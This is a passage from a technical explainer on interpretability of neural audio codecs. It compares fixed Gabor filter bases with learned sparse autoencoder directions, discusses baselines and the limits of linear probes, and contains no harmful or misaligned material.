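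The learned directions may still be useful. In the version with slight movement, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. A direction of length 1 can meet that condition and still have a component of 0.6 along something it has learned. Training also adjusts thresholds and the matrix that remains free. Shi and colleagues add that trained directions did markedly better than frozen ones in another test, which involved controlling how a language model chooses between two names. The main implication is that high scores on descriptions or probes don't establish that an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

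For their random baseline for Mimi, Wang and colleagues picked random directions from a fully trained autoencoder. The comparison therefore supports their method of selecting directions, but not the claim that training found meaningful ones. Testing that claim would require also steering a codec with a partly frozen autoencoder.

### What a fixed and a learned basis assume

The Gabor method's filters combine successive time steps within one channel of the latent, whereas Wang and colleagues' sparse autoencoders for codecs combine the channels at one time step and treat each step independently.

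| | Gabor filters | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Main assumption | Components are narrow in frequency and steady for the length of a filter | Only a few directions are active at once |
| Source of the axes | Chosen in advance | Learned from many activations |
| Meaning of an axis | A latent frequency, which may correspond to several input frequencies | Inferred afterwards from examples and edits |
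| Repeated runs | Same filters | Directions may differ |

Each method can therefore separate components that the other can't. Gabor filters can separate two components that have different latent frequencies but the same pattern across channels, while an autoencoder that takes a single time step as input cannot. The autoencoder may be able to separate components that share a latent frequency but differ in their pattern across channels, as the D and F♯ above might, which Gabor filters can't do. Training a sparse autoencoder on the filter outputs of all channels together would combine the two approaches.

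The assumption of sparsity may not suit every codec. Aparin and colleagues also tried EnCodec but left it out because its representation was not sparse enough. Paek and colleagues and Wang and colleagues did use it. A sustained chord may have many components at every moment, while a word usually has few of the properties that a language model can represent.

Linear axes may also miss part of what a network represents. In *Feature Encoding in VAE-based Audio Decoders*, non-linear probes on natural audio reached an average R² of 0.56 across pitch, tempo and two measures of timbre, 0.152 higher than linear probes on the same activations. An invertible linear change of basis cannot raise the linear probes' R², because a linear probe can incorporate the same change into its weights. A sparse autoencoder selects its active directions non-linearly, so it might recover some of the difference, but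 only if the network's features are sparse, as it assumes.
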